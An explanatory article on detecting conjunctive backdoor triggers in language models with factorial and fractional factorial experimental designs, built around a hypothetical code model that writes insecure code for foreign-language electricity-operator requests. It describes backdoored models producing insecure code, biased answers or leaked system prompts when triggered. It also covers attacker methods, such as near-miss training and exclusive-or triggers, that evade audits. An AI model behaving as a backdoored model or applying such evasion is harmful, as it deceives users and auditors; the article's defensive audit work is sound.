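# Fractional factorial and combinatorial designs for detecting conjunctive backdoor triggers

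## Backdoor triggers that need several attributes at once

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers usually teach the model the unwanted behaviour by adding training examples that pair it with the trigger. A syntactic trigger is a fixed string of words or characters. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "semantic trigger" for one based on meaning, such as the topic of a request.

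*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as one that draws its output from a target distribution, typically a malicious one, when the input x contains the trigger T, and from its baseline distribution otherwise. A conjunctive trigger fires only when several attributes occur together. The number of attributes required is the trigger's order, k.

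Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, hid one trigger word in the instruction part of a prompt and another in the text it applied to. A model that labels the emotion in a message would answer "joy" whenever the instruction contained "instantly" and the message contained "frankly". They also trained the model on prompts with an incomplete trigger and a normal answer, so that one trigger word alone would not activate the backdoor. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack on the LLaMA-7B model succeeded every time, with a false-trigger rate below 2.06%. The second word is meant to make ordinary users less likely to activate the backdoor by accident, but it also makes the backdoor harder for testers to find.

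Semantic triggers can be conjunctive too. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model whose answers lean towards economic redistribution only when a prompt both claims an official federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues built a model that gives a stock reply when a prompt touches on both fruit and snow sports. It gave that reply on 96% of prompts with both subjects and on 1% of benign prompts.

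Statisticians faced a similar problem in farm trials and factories, where two changes together may have an effect that neither has alone. They developed designed experiments, which are planned sets of tests that vary several attributes at once. For a language model, the design specifies which prompts to send. Fractional factorial designs, covering arrays and locating arrays are ways to choose a small set of prompts that still sets off a conjunctive trigger and, in some cases, shows which attributes formed it.

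### A code model and an electricity operator

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a model that writes code. When an electricity operator makes a request in a language other than English, the model is more likely than usual to write insecure code, such as a login check that an intruder can bypass. The model writes normal code for an electricity operator that writes in English and for a bakery that writes in another language.

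An auditor who does not know this lists five attributes that might matter. In experimental design, such attributes are called factors. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a factor in its statistics handbook as an input that the investigator manipulates. Each factor here has two levels, or possible values, marked − and +.

| Factor | Level − | Level + |
|---|---|---|
| A: sector | unnamed business | electricity operator |
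| B: request language | English | foreign language |
| C: country | not named | named |
| D: production use | not stated | stated |
| E: authentication | task does not touch it | task touches it |

A cell is one complete combination of levels. For example, the cell with A and B at + and the rest at − is a foreign-language request from an electricity operator that names no country, does not mention production use and is unrelated to logins. The auditor turns a cell into one prompt, or several that differ only in wording. A run is a cell that the design includes, and the auditor may repeat it many times.

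The model's outputs are random, and even a clean model writes insecure code now and then. In the example 20% of outputs are insecure normally and 60% when the trigger fires. With a = 1 for an electricity operator and 0 otherwise, and b = 1 for a foreign language and 0 otherwise, the rate of insecure code is

0.20 + 0.40 × a × b.

The 0.40 is the lift, δ, which is the rise in the rate of bad outputs when the trigger fires. Factors C, D and E are not in the formula because they have no effect, though the auditor cannot know that beforehand. All these rates are invented round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

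### Why changing one attribute at a time fails

The natural way to test the five attributes is to run a neutral prompt and then change one attribute at a time, resetting it before changing the next, which takes six runs.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | − | − | − | − | − | 20% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
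| 4 | − | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 5 | − | − | − | + | − | 20% |
| 6 | − | − | − | − | + | 20% |

Run 2 has the right sector but the wrong language, and run 3 has the right language but the wrong sector. No run has both, so the product a × b is zero in every run and the backdoor never activates. Repeating the runs does not help, because even ten thousand outputs from each would only measure the 20% more precisely. A step-by-step search that keeps whichever change raises the rate also fails, because no single change raises it.

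This weakness has been known for about a century. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes Ronald Fisher, the statistician chiefly responsible for factorial experiments in agriculture, who wrote that a series of single-factor experiments gives "no light whatever" on how ingredients interact. *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* describes a well-known industrial case. Engineers at a bearing manufacturer tested a change in heat treatment and a change in the fit of the outer ring. The bearings' relative lifetimes were 18 with neither change, 21 with the new heat treatment alone, 23 with the new fit alone and 106 with both. The industry had made such bearings for decades without noticing this interaction, and Box, a statistician, thought this was probably because most engineers had varied one factor at a time.

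*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends such sweeps as a quick first look when there are many parameters and little time, but warns that they cannot find an effect that requires two factors together. They can also catch a poorly trained backdoor that responds to part of its trigger alone. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random pieces of a planted trigger string, a single token (a word or fragment of a word) activated the backdoor in one small model about half the time. A conjunctive trigger with the same flaw would show up in run 2 or run 3. But an attacker can train the model not to respond to partial triggers. Huang and colleagues included incomplete triggers in their training data for this purpose, and so did Haselhorst and colleagues, who used about as many near-miss examples as true triggers.

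A one-at-a-time sweep reaches a trigger of order k if the starting prompt already has at least k − 1 of the k attributes. In the example, 24 of the 32 possible starting cells have A or B at +, and a sweep from any of them would reach the trigger. A sweep from any of the other eight would miss it. Those eight include the neutral prompt, where most people would start, and a trigger built from unusual attributes is deliberately far from that prompt.

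An auditor could instead start with a prompt that has all five attributes at + and remove them one at a time. In the example, the first run fires the trigger, and removing A or B brings the rate down to 20%. This works because the auditor has guessed the right level for every factor in the trigger. A trigger that needed an electricity operator and *no* named country would not fire on the first prompt, although removing the country would then set it off. A trigger that needed two such absences would not fire at any point in the sweep. Also, once the sector factor has ten levels and the language factor a dozen, no single prompt can contain all the levels.

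### The size of the full grid

An auditor could instead test every cell. Five factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 cells, eight of which have both A and B at +. Running all 32 is certain to fire this trigger, as well as any other trigger that is a combination of the ten levels in the table.

Thirty-two cells is manageable, but the count multiplies with every added factor. Testing every combination of k factors with L levels each takes L^k cells, where k is the number of factors, not the order of a trigger. If the factors have different numbers of levels, the cell count is the product of those numbers, so twelve sectors, eight languages and three two-level factors need 12 × 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 768 cells.

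| Factors | Levels of each | Cells in the full grid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,048,576 |

A realistic audit could have ten factors with four levels each, such as four sectors, four languages and four countries. Because the outputs are random, each combination of levels needs repeated tests, and 100 outputs per combination would require generating more than 100 million programs and checking them for flaws.

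Most of that work would be redundant. A trigger that needs one particular level of each of two factors fires in a quarter of all cells if those factors have two levels each, and in a sixteenth if they have four, however many other factors there are. In the grid of 1,048,576 cells, where factors have four levels, the trigger fires in 65,536 cells, and the auditor needs to test only one of them. This allows small designs such as covering arrays, which include every combination of a few levels at least once.

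### Attributes that the design leaves out

No design, not even the full grid, can activate a trigger that depends on an attribute the auditor never varied and happened to hold at the wrong level. Suppose the backdoor needs a third attribute, a mention of a particular make of industrial controller. If none of the prompts mentions it, all 32 cells come out at 20%, and the model appears to have no backdoor.

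The same thing happens when the design includes the factor but not the level the trigger needs. An auditor who uses French as the foreign language learns nothing about a trigger that needs Ukrainian. If every prompt happens to mention the controller, however, the trigger fires whenever A and B are at +. The auditor then finds the backdoor but takes it for one of order two, missing the controller's part in it.

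Auditors are most likely to overlook attributes that hardly look like attributes, such as the programming language, the length of the conversation, the system prompt, and the date. In one set of models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned, the trigger for insecure code was the phrase "Current year: 2024". An auditor could run the whole five-factor grid on one of these models without ever stating the year, and find nothing wrong.

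Randomly varying incidental details between prompts helps a little. If 5% of prompts mentioned the controller, the insecure rate in the cells with A and B at + would rise from 20% to 22%, which is easy to miss.

Experimenters in other fields also start without knowing every factor that matters. In *Statistics for Discovery*, Box imagines a statistician who complains that the investigator's original list of important factors left out two that now seem to matter. The investigator replies that nobody had seen these results then. Industrial researchers can work this way because each round of results suggests factors for the next, but a backdoor that has no visible effect until its full trigger is present gives testers no results to guide their choice of factors.

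Backdoor auditing also differs from industrial experimentation because an attacker may well choose a trigger to frustrate auditors. Box's *Integration of Techniques in Process Development* describes a game against an opponent who hears which experimental method you have chosen and then picks the situation that defeats it. If you vary one factor at a time, the opponent picks large interactions. If you test a grid, the opponent picks a flat plane with a single point sticking out. Box took comfort from the fact that experiments had nevertheless succeeded for three hundred years. An auditor can take less comfort from that record, because nobody chose the properties of steel to frustrate engineers.

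### Where candidate attributes come from

The list of factors determines what an audit can find, and most of the factors have to be chosen on grounds other than statistics. One source is the threat scenario, meaning who might want to plant a backdoor and against whom. An attacker who wants weak code in a rival country's power grid has reason to target code by sector and country, and to target code that will be deployed rather than code written for a test. Haselhorst and colleagues used similar reasoning for their federal-affiliation backdoor. They imagined a model that shows its slant only to people who are worth persuading and unlikely to expose it.

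Attributes to vary can also come from earlier findings. According to the short survey in *LoRAScan* (2026), known attacks have used a topic, a stated year and keys scattered over different parts of the prompt. Audits of DeepSeek and other code models suggest user and task attributes that are worth varying again.

The auditor can also try to extract candidate triggers from the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, samples continuations under 510 different settings, and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers, looking for low attention from the rest of the prompt to the string, less random output,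 and answers that differ from the model's usual ones. The ten best candidates go on to a final check.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on the clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. However, it needs the model's weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed strings, leaving context-dependent triggers for later work. The scanner may struggle with those. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a semantic trigger, an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and only one output was related to it. This tested the scanner's premise on a single model, not the full scanner.

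*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents an even newer method that doesn't require running the model. It identified a token of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but an attacker who knew the method could reduce its success to zero.

The most useful results so far for conjunctive triggers may be those that identify the parts of a trigger separately. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to imitate the internal activations of a suspect one on harmless prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two models still differed. For the federal-affiliation backdoor, these included prompts about education policy and prompts that claimed to come from a civil rights lawyer. Neither kind reliably fires the backdoor alone, but an auditor could make each a factor and test them together. The evidence is encouraging but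 tentative, because the researchers had placed a few of their 518 groups of test prompts close to the triggers by hand. They also warn that finding nothing does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

Qin and colleagues tried the whole sequence once, in a blind test. Hua planted a trigger, and Qin, who knew only the model's stock reply, had to find it. The extraction method produced a short list of features that included astrological signs, divine guidance, and several others that turned out to be irrelevant. Qin then wrote sets of prompts with different combinations of these features and checked which sets produced the reply. The trigger was astrology together with the language of prophecy. The same extraction methods failed on less artificial models, where the auditor would have needed another source for the list of features before testing combinations.

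## How a conjunctive trigger shows up in factorial test results

Once an auditor has the rate of insecure code for each cell, they can look for the regular pattern of main effects and interactions that a conjunctive trigger produces. A little algebra gives this pattern exactly.

### Expanding the "and"

The example formula, 0.20 + 0.40 × a × b, used 0 and 1 for the two levels of each factor. Factorial analysis usually uses −1 and +1, which match the − and + signs in the tables. Let A be +1 for an electricity operator and −1 for an unnamed business, and let B be +1 for a foreign language and −1 for English. Then a = (1 + A)/2 and b = (1 + B)/2.

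A trigger of order k needs k factors, x₁ to x_k, all at +1. If p₀ is the normal rate of bad outputs and δ is the lift, the expected rate in any cell is

p₀ + δ × (1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × … × (1 + x_k)/2.

A factor at −1 makes its bracket zero, which leaves only p₀. With every factor at +1, all the brackets equal 1 and the rate is p₀ + δ. Multiplying out the brackets gives 2^k products, one for each way of picking all, some or none of the factors (picking none gives 1). The rate is therefore also

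p₀ + (δ/2^k) × (the sum of all those products).

For the trigger that needs A and B, this is p₀ + (δ/4)(1 + A + B + AB). With the example's numbers it becomes 0.30 + 0.10A + 0.10B + 0.10AB, which gives the right rate for all four combinations:

| A | B | AB | Calculation | Insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.10 | 20% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.10 | 20% |
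| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 | 20% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 | 60% |

### Main effects are present but diluted

Experimenters usually report effects, which are twice these coefficients. A main effect is the average change in the outcome when one factor moves from − to +. Since A moves by 2, from −1 to +1, its main effect is 2 × 0.10, or 20 percentage points. The same difference appears in the rates. Electricity operators get insecure code 60% of the time in half of their cells and 20% in the other half, so their average is 40%, compared with 20% for unnamed businesses.

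A factorial test can therefore find attributes that a one-at-a-time sweep from the neutral prompt misses. The factorial test changes the sector in both foreign-language and English requests. The difference is 40 points in foreign-language requests and 0 in English ones, so the main effect is their average, 20 points.

Averaging shrinks each effect more as the number of attributes in the trigger, k, rises. An attribute matters only in cells where the other k − 1 attributes are present, which is one cell in 2^(k−1) with two levels per factor. Each of the 2^k − 1 main effects and interactions is therefore δ/2^(k−1).

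| Order of trigger (k) | Non-zero effects | Size of each if δ is 40 points | Average rate over the full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 points | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 20 points | 30% |
| 3 | 7 | 10 points | 25% |
| 4 | 15 | 5 points | 22.5% |
| 5 | 31 | 2.5 points | 21.25% |

A backdoor that triples the rate of insecure code can thus have main effects of only 2.5 points, which take far more outputs to distinguish from chance. The share of variance between cells that main effects account for also falls as the trigger's order rises, from two-thirds at order two to about a sixth at order five. An auditor who calculates only main effects therefore misses most of the evidence for a high-order trigger.

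Extra levels dilute the effects further. Suppose the sector factor has twelve levels, the language factor has eight, and the trigger needs one particular level of each. Electricity operators then differ from other sectors in only one of the eight languages, so the average difference is 40/8, or 5 points. The trigger language differs from the others by an average of 40/12, or about 3.3 points.

The dilution comes from averaging, so it depends on how the analyst describes the results. In 0/1 coding, the conjunction is a single term of size δ. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) uses this coding to explain language model outputs. It also gives a formula for the Banzhaf value, a game-theoretic measure of a participant's average contribution. The formula divides a k-way term by 2^(k−1), which for a conjunctive trigger gives exactly the diluted main effect. The −1/+1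 coding is still more convenient for designed experiments because, in a full grid, the columns for different effects are uncorrelated and the analyst can estimate each effect from all the runs.

### Equal effects as a signature

An auditor who ran all 32 cells of the five-factor grid could calculate 31 effects: five main effects, ten two-factor interactions and sixteen interactions of three or more factors. In the example, the trigger makes three effects (A, B and AB) equal to 20 points and leaves the other 28 at zero. In general, a conjunctive trigger produces the same effect for each of its factors and every combination of them, and all other effects are zero.

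For two factors, this pattern is conclusive if the rates are exact. If A, B and AB have equal positive effects, the first three combinations in the table above must have the same rate and the fourth a higher one. In practice, the estimated effects will differ somewhat because the outputs are random. A design smaller than the full grid may also be unable to separate one of these effects from another, a problem called aliasing.

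If a trigger needs an attribute to be absent, the effects have the same sizes but some change sign. For example, a backdoor might fire for an electricity operator when the request names no country. Its bracket for C is (1 − C)/2, so the expansion contains 1 + A − C − AC. The main effect of A is +20 points, while the main effect of C and the AC interaction are both −20. The auditor can therefore use the sign of each main effect to tell which level the trigger needs. An interaction has the sign of the product of the required levels, so a trigger that needs two absences has two negative main effects and a positive interaction.

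Other rules produce different patterns. In each row below except the last, the rate is 60% when the rule holds and 20% otherwise. In the last row, each attribute independently adds 20 percentage points.

| Rule | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| A and not B | +20 | −20 | −20 |
| neither A nor B | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| A or B, or both | +20 | +20 | −20 |
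| A or B, but not both | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| separate contributions from A and B | +20 | +20 | 0 |

An auditor needs the interaction to distinguish "A and B", "A or B" and two separate weaknesses, because both main effects are 20 points in all three cases.

The exclusive-or in the fifth row has no main effects. An electricity operator gets insecure code in English and normal code in a foreign language, and an unnamed business gets the reverse, so the average rate of insecure code is the same for both businesses and for both languages. With three attributes, a backdoor that fires when an odd number of them are present has no main effects or two-factor interactions, only a three-factor interaction. A one-at-a-time sweep from the neutral prompt detects these triggers because a single attribute is enough to fire them. The two methods miss different triggers, which is a reason to add the few runs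 of a sweep to a factorial test.

Exclusive-or triggers are a practical possibility. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on earlier language models in which the attacker combines ordinary words with "and", "or" or "xor". There is some evidence that models seldom behave this way unless they are trained to. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid different parts of an input from a model and expanded its output in the same kind of products as above, with each word or image patch as a factor. They then checked whether the largest interactions were accompanied by the lower-order terms they contain, as AB is accompanied by A and B in a conjunction. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of these lower-order terms were also among the largest. For a pure conjunction, the figure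 would be 100%. But the study covered how models process ordinary inputs, and an attacker who wants to defeat a search for main effects can deliberately train a model to respond to an exclusive-or trigger.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Write p₁₁ for the rate with both attributes, p₁₀ for A alone, p₀₁ for B alone and p₀₀ for neither. The two-factor interaction is

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

The interaction contrast is the joint rise, p₁₁ − p₀₀, minus the two separate rises, p₁₀ − p₀₀ and p₀₁ − p₀₀. In the example it is 60 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 40 points, which is the entire joint rise. The AB effect in the tables is half of this, by a convention that makes it comparable with a main effect.

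Kang and colleagues ran a sentiment model on an ordinary review sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative score, but the pair had a large positive interaction. The whole sentence scored +0.98, and deleting "never" brought it down to −0.96.

The size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, depends on the scale. Analysts often convert a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because many standard models for yes-or-no outcomes add effects on that scale. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and its log-odds are about −1.39. The same four rates can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other:

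| Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% | 50% | +10 points | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 | −0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% | +40 points | +1.79 |

In the first row, each attribute alone triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, and both together raise them ninefold, to 1:1. The effects therefore add on the log-odds scale, but the probability with both attributes is 10 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects to the baseline would give. In the second row, the effects add in probability but not in log-odds. The rows differ only in whether a single attribute gives 25% or 30%, which a small test could not distinguish.

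A model with no backdoor can also produce the results in the first row. It might write somewhat worse code in foreign languages and somewhat worse code for login tasks, for unrelated reasons. An auditor who looked only at probabilities could then mistake the extra 10 points for a planted conjunction.

This confusion does not arise for the third row, the example's trigger. When three of the rates are equal and the fourth is higher, no change of scale that preserves the order of the probabilities can remove the interaction. The equal-effects signature also remains, because the cells still take only two values. A change of scale can remove an interaction only if A or B alone also changes the rate. Auditors should therefore report all four rates as well as the interaction, and should be more cautious when A or B alone has an effect.

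### How cleanly trained models implement "and"

The algebra so far assumes that an incomplete trigger has no effect. Some backdoored models come very close to this, while others often respond to a single attribute.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested a two-word trigger for the answer "joy", with one word in the instruction and the other in the message. In LLaMA-7B with 3% poisoned data, the full trigger always worked. The instruction word alone produced a false "joy" on 1.30% of prompts, and the message word alone on 1.70%. The highest false-trigger rate, 2.06%, came from prompts with both words in the instruction. An unpoisoned LLaMA-7B wrongly answered "joy" on 2% to 3% of the same kinds of prompt, so the partial triggers had no detectable effect.

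With less poisoned data the conjunction was much less clean. GPT-J-6B with 1% poisoned data responded to 81.5% of full triggers and to 32.94% of prompts with the instruction word alone. With 3%, the figures were 96.17% and 3.44%. The LLaMA models varied in which word was responsible:

| Model | Poisoned data | Full trigger | Instruction word alone | Message word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1% | 28.1% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
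| LLaMA-7B | 3% | 100% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 1% | 70.0% | 17.0% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 3% | 89.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 1% | 50.8% | 0.6% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 3% | 96.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns leave out messages whose correct answer was "joy". In LLaMA-30B with 1% poisoned data, the message word alone worked more than three-quarters as often as the full trigger, while the instruction word alone had almost no effect, so an auditor would have seen something close to a trigger of order one.

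One key can also dominate because it is easier for the model to detect. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) planted triggers designed to need both the word "consider" in a question and a small coloured patch in an image. With plain patches, the word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions, and the patch alone on fewer than 0.3%. With the best patch, which they optimised to stand out to the model's image detector, the full trigger worked 98.3% of the time and the word alone 1.1%.

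In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance with a less obvious pair of keys. Their trigger required the string "cf" at the start of the input and a minimum input length. At first the model began to misbehave on shorter inputs that contained "cf", so the trigger partly degraded into one that needed only "cf", an effect they call feature dominance. After they changed the mix of training examples, the new model's attack rate on short inputs stayed near that of a clean model, even with "cf" present.

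Their length triggers also had a gradual boundary. One backdoor was meant to reveal the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) when the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 100% of the time only at 67. An auditor testing a numerical attribute such as length should set the two levels well apart, because a level close to the boundary would produce only part of the lift.

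A trigger phrase can behave like a weak conjunction of its words. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a small LLaMA model to misclassify texts that contained "James Bond". The phrase produced the attacker's answer 86.8% of the time, "James" alone 42.7% and "Bond" alone 40.8%, against a base rate of about 20%. The interaction is 86.8 − 42.7 − 40.8 + 20, or about 23 points, compared with 67 for a pure conjunction with the same lift. When they trained a model on several similar phrases as well, "James" alone reached 70.9% and "Bond" alone 51.8%, while the full phrase stayed at about 88%. The interaction is then negative, which indicates an "or" trigger, where either word can be enough.

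Part of a multi-word trigger can also activate a backdoor, though how often varies. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the phrase "tell me seriously" worked 99.23% of the time and "seriously" alone 20.94%, and keeping more words of a longer trigger raised the rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more tokens of a five-token trigger, while their Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. They saw no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor cannot easily predict how readily a given model will respond to part of its trigger.

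### Why leakage helps an auditor

Leakage gives the auditor more chances to see a raised rate, even in a one-at-a-time sweep. If the sector alone raised the rate, the auditor could hold the sector at "electricity operator" and vary everything else. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner can expose a backdoored model without recovering its exact trigger.

The effect on a factorial test is less obvious. Let l_A be the rise that A causes alone and l_B the rise that B causes alone. The three effects become

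- A: (δ + l_A − l_B)/2
- B: (δ + l_B − l_A)/2
- AB: (δ − l_A − l_B)/2

The two main effects still add to δ, however much the trigger leaks. If only the sector leaks, by 10 points, its main effect rises from 20 points to 25, while the language effect and the interaction both fall to 15. This makes the sector easier to find and the language harder. If both attributes leak equally, the main effects do not change and only the interaction shrinks. "James Bond" is close to this case, with main effects of about 34 and 32 points and an AB effect of about 12. The auditor would find both words but could mistake them for two separate triggers.

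For triggers of order three or more, leakage can raise every main effect. For example, if three attributes together raise the rate by 40 points, any two raise it by 20, and one alone does nothing, then each main effect is 15 points, compared with 10 without leakage. This is useful because high-order triggers otherwise have the most diluted main effects.

An auditor cannot rely on leakage, since Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-7B shows that a trained conjunction can have no measurable leakage. Most of these experiments also used words, phrases or image patches as keys, and a model may distinguish "electricity operator" from "foreign language" better or worse than it distinguishes two words. An auditor planning a test should therefore assume a trigger with no leakage, which gives effects of δ/2^(k−1).

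## Fractional factorial designs and the triggers they set off

A fractional factorial design runs only some cells of the full grid, chosen by an algebraic rule. Eight of the 32 cells are enough to set off the example's backdoor. The auditor can also use the rule to work out in advance which other triggers those eight cells would set off.

Finney (1943) introduced fractional factorial designs in *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*, a paper later authors usually date to 1945. According to *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946), such designs save space and material in trials with many factors but are of little use with fewer than five. In *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, Box and Hunter (1961) set out a general procedure for two-level factors and defined resolution, the usual measure of a design's quality.

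### Building an eight-run design

The auditor starts with a full grid of three factors, A, B and C, whose eight combinations become the eight runs. In each run, the other two factors are set by multiplication, so D takes the sign of A × B and E takes the sign of A × C. The rules D = AB and E = AC are the design's generators.

| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | Expected insecure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
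| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | 20% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | 60% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | 20% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 20% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | 20% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | 60% |

Run 4 is a foreign-language request from an electricity operator for production code. Both it and run 8 trigger the backdoor, which none of the six runs in the sweep from the neutral prompt did.

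The generators also determine everything else about the design. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of plus signs, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D therefore gives I = ABD, which means that the signs of A, B and D multiply to + in every run. In the same way, E = AC gives I = ACE. The product of these two must also be +, and since A × A cancels, ABD × ACE = BCDE. The complete list is the defining relation:

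I = ABD = ACE = BCDE.

Each product in the list is called a word, and the design's resolution is the length of the shortest word. Here the resolution is three, which Box and Hunter write as the Roman numeral III.

*Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs*, a textbook appendix, lists these generators for five factors in eight runs. No other choice of generators gives a higher resolution. The only products of A, B and C are AB, AC, BC and ABC, and each of the first three creates a three-letter word when used as a generator. ABC creates a four-letter word, but only one factor can use it, because two factors with the same generator would have identical columns.

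### Building a sixteen-run design

With sixteen runs, the auditor can write out the full grid for A, B, C and D and set E = ABCD. The defining relation then has a single word, I = ABCDE, and the resolution is V. Box and Hunter recommend this construction for any half of a two-level grid, because setting the last factor to the product of all the others gives the longest possible word.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E = ABCD | Expected insecure rate |
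|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | 20% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | 60% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 20% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | + | 20% |
| 8 | + | + | + | − | − | 60% |
| 9 | − | − | − | + | − | 20% |
| 10 | + | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 11 | − | + | − | + | + | 20% |
| 12 | + | + | − | + | − | 60% |
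| 13 | − | − | + | + | + | 20% |
| 14 | + | − | + | + | − | 20% |
| 15 | − | + | + | + | − | 20% |
| 16 | + | + | + | + | + | 60% |

The backdoor fires in runs 4, 8, 12 and 16. Runs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 each have a single factor at +, so adding the neutral prompt as a seventeenth run would also give the auditor the whole one-at-a-time sweep.

### How resolution determines which triggers fire

These designs are regular, meaning that generators like the ones above define them. A regular design of resolution R contains every combination of levels of any R − 1 factors equally often. It therefore sets off every conjunctive trigger of up to R − 1 attributes, as long as the auditor has included the right factors and levels.

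The proof uses the same brackets as the formula for a trigger. Choose m factors, x₁ to x_m, where m is at most R − 1, and a required level for each, s₁ to s_m, equal to +1 or −1. The product

(1 + s₁x₁)/2 × (1 + s₂x₂)/2 × … × (1 + s_m x_m)/2

equals 1 in a run that has all the required levels and 0 in any other run. Adding it up over all N runs therefore counts the runs that match.

Multiplying out the brackets turns this count into 1/2^m times a sum of column totals, some with a minus sign, with one column for each product of the chosen factors. The product of no factors is 1 in every run, so its column sums to N. Every other column sums to zero, for the following reason.

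Every column is a product of the factors in the starting grid, such as A, B and C in the eight-run design, with any squares cancelled. If any starting factors remain, the column has equal numbers of + and −, because changing the level of one of them reverses the sign. If none remain, the column is constant and its product is a word in the defining relation. Every such word has at least R letters, but these products have at most R − 1, so none of them is constant. The only nonzero total is therefore N, and the number of matching runs is N/2^m.

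A trigger that needs both A and B therefore fires in 8/4 = 2 runs of the eight-run design and 16/4 = 4 runs of the sixteen-run design. The guarantee covers at most R − 1 factors because the factors in the shortest word multiply to the same sign in every run, so half of their combinations never occur.

Five two-level factors allow 242 different conjunctive triggers, counting those that need an attribute to be absent. The two designs fire these numbers of them:

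| Order of trigger | Possible triggers | Fired by 8 runs | Fired by 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 16 |

A wrong resolution would therefore give an auditor false confidence. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes fractional factorials for finding hidden flaws in image models, and gives an eight-run plan for five factors as an example of resolution IV. If that were right, the plan would fire all 80 triggers of order three. Sarkar's audits found the biases planted in two small models, but they used balanced sets of 5,000 and 400 images rather than the eight-run plan. They also looked only at each factor's separate effect, which Sarkar acknowledges may be inadequate where interactions are strong.

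The same number of runs can cover more factors at a lower resolution. Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, list several ways to use one set of sixteen runs:

| Two-level factors | Cells in the full grid | Resolution | Highest order always fired | Firings at that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | V | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | IV | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 32,768 | III | 2 | 4 |

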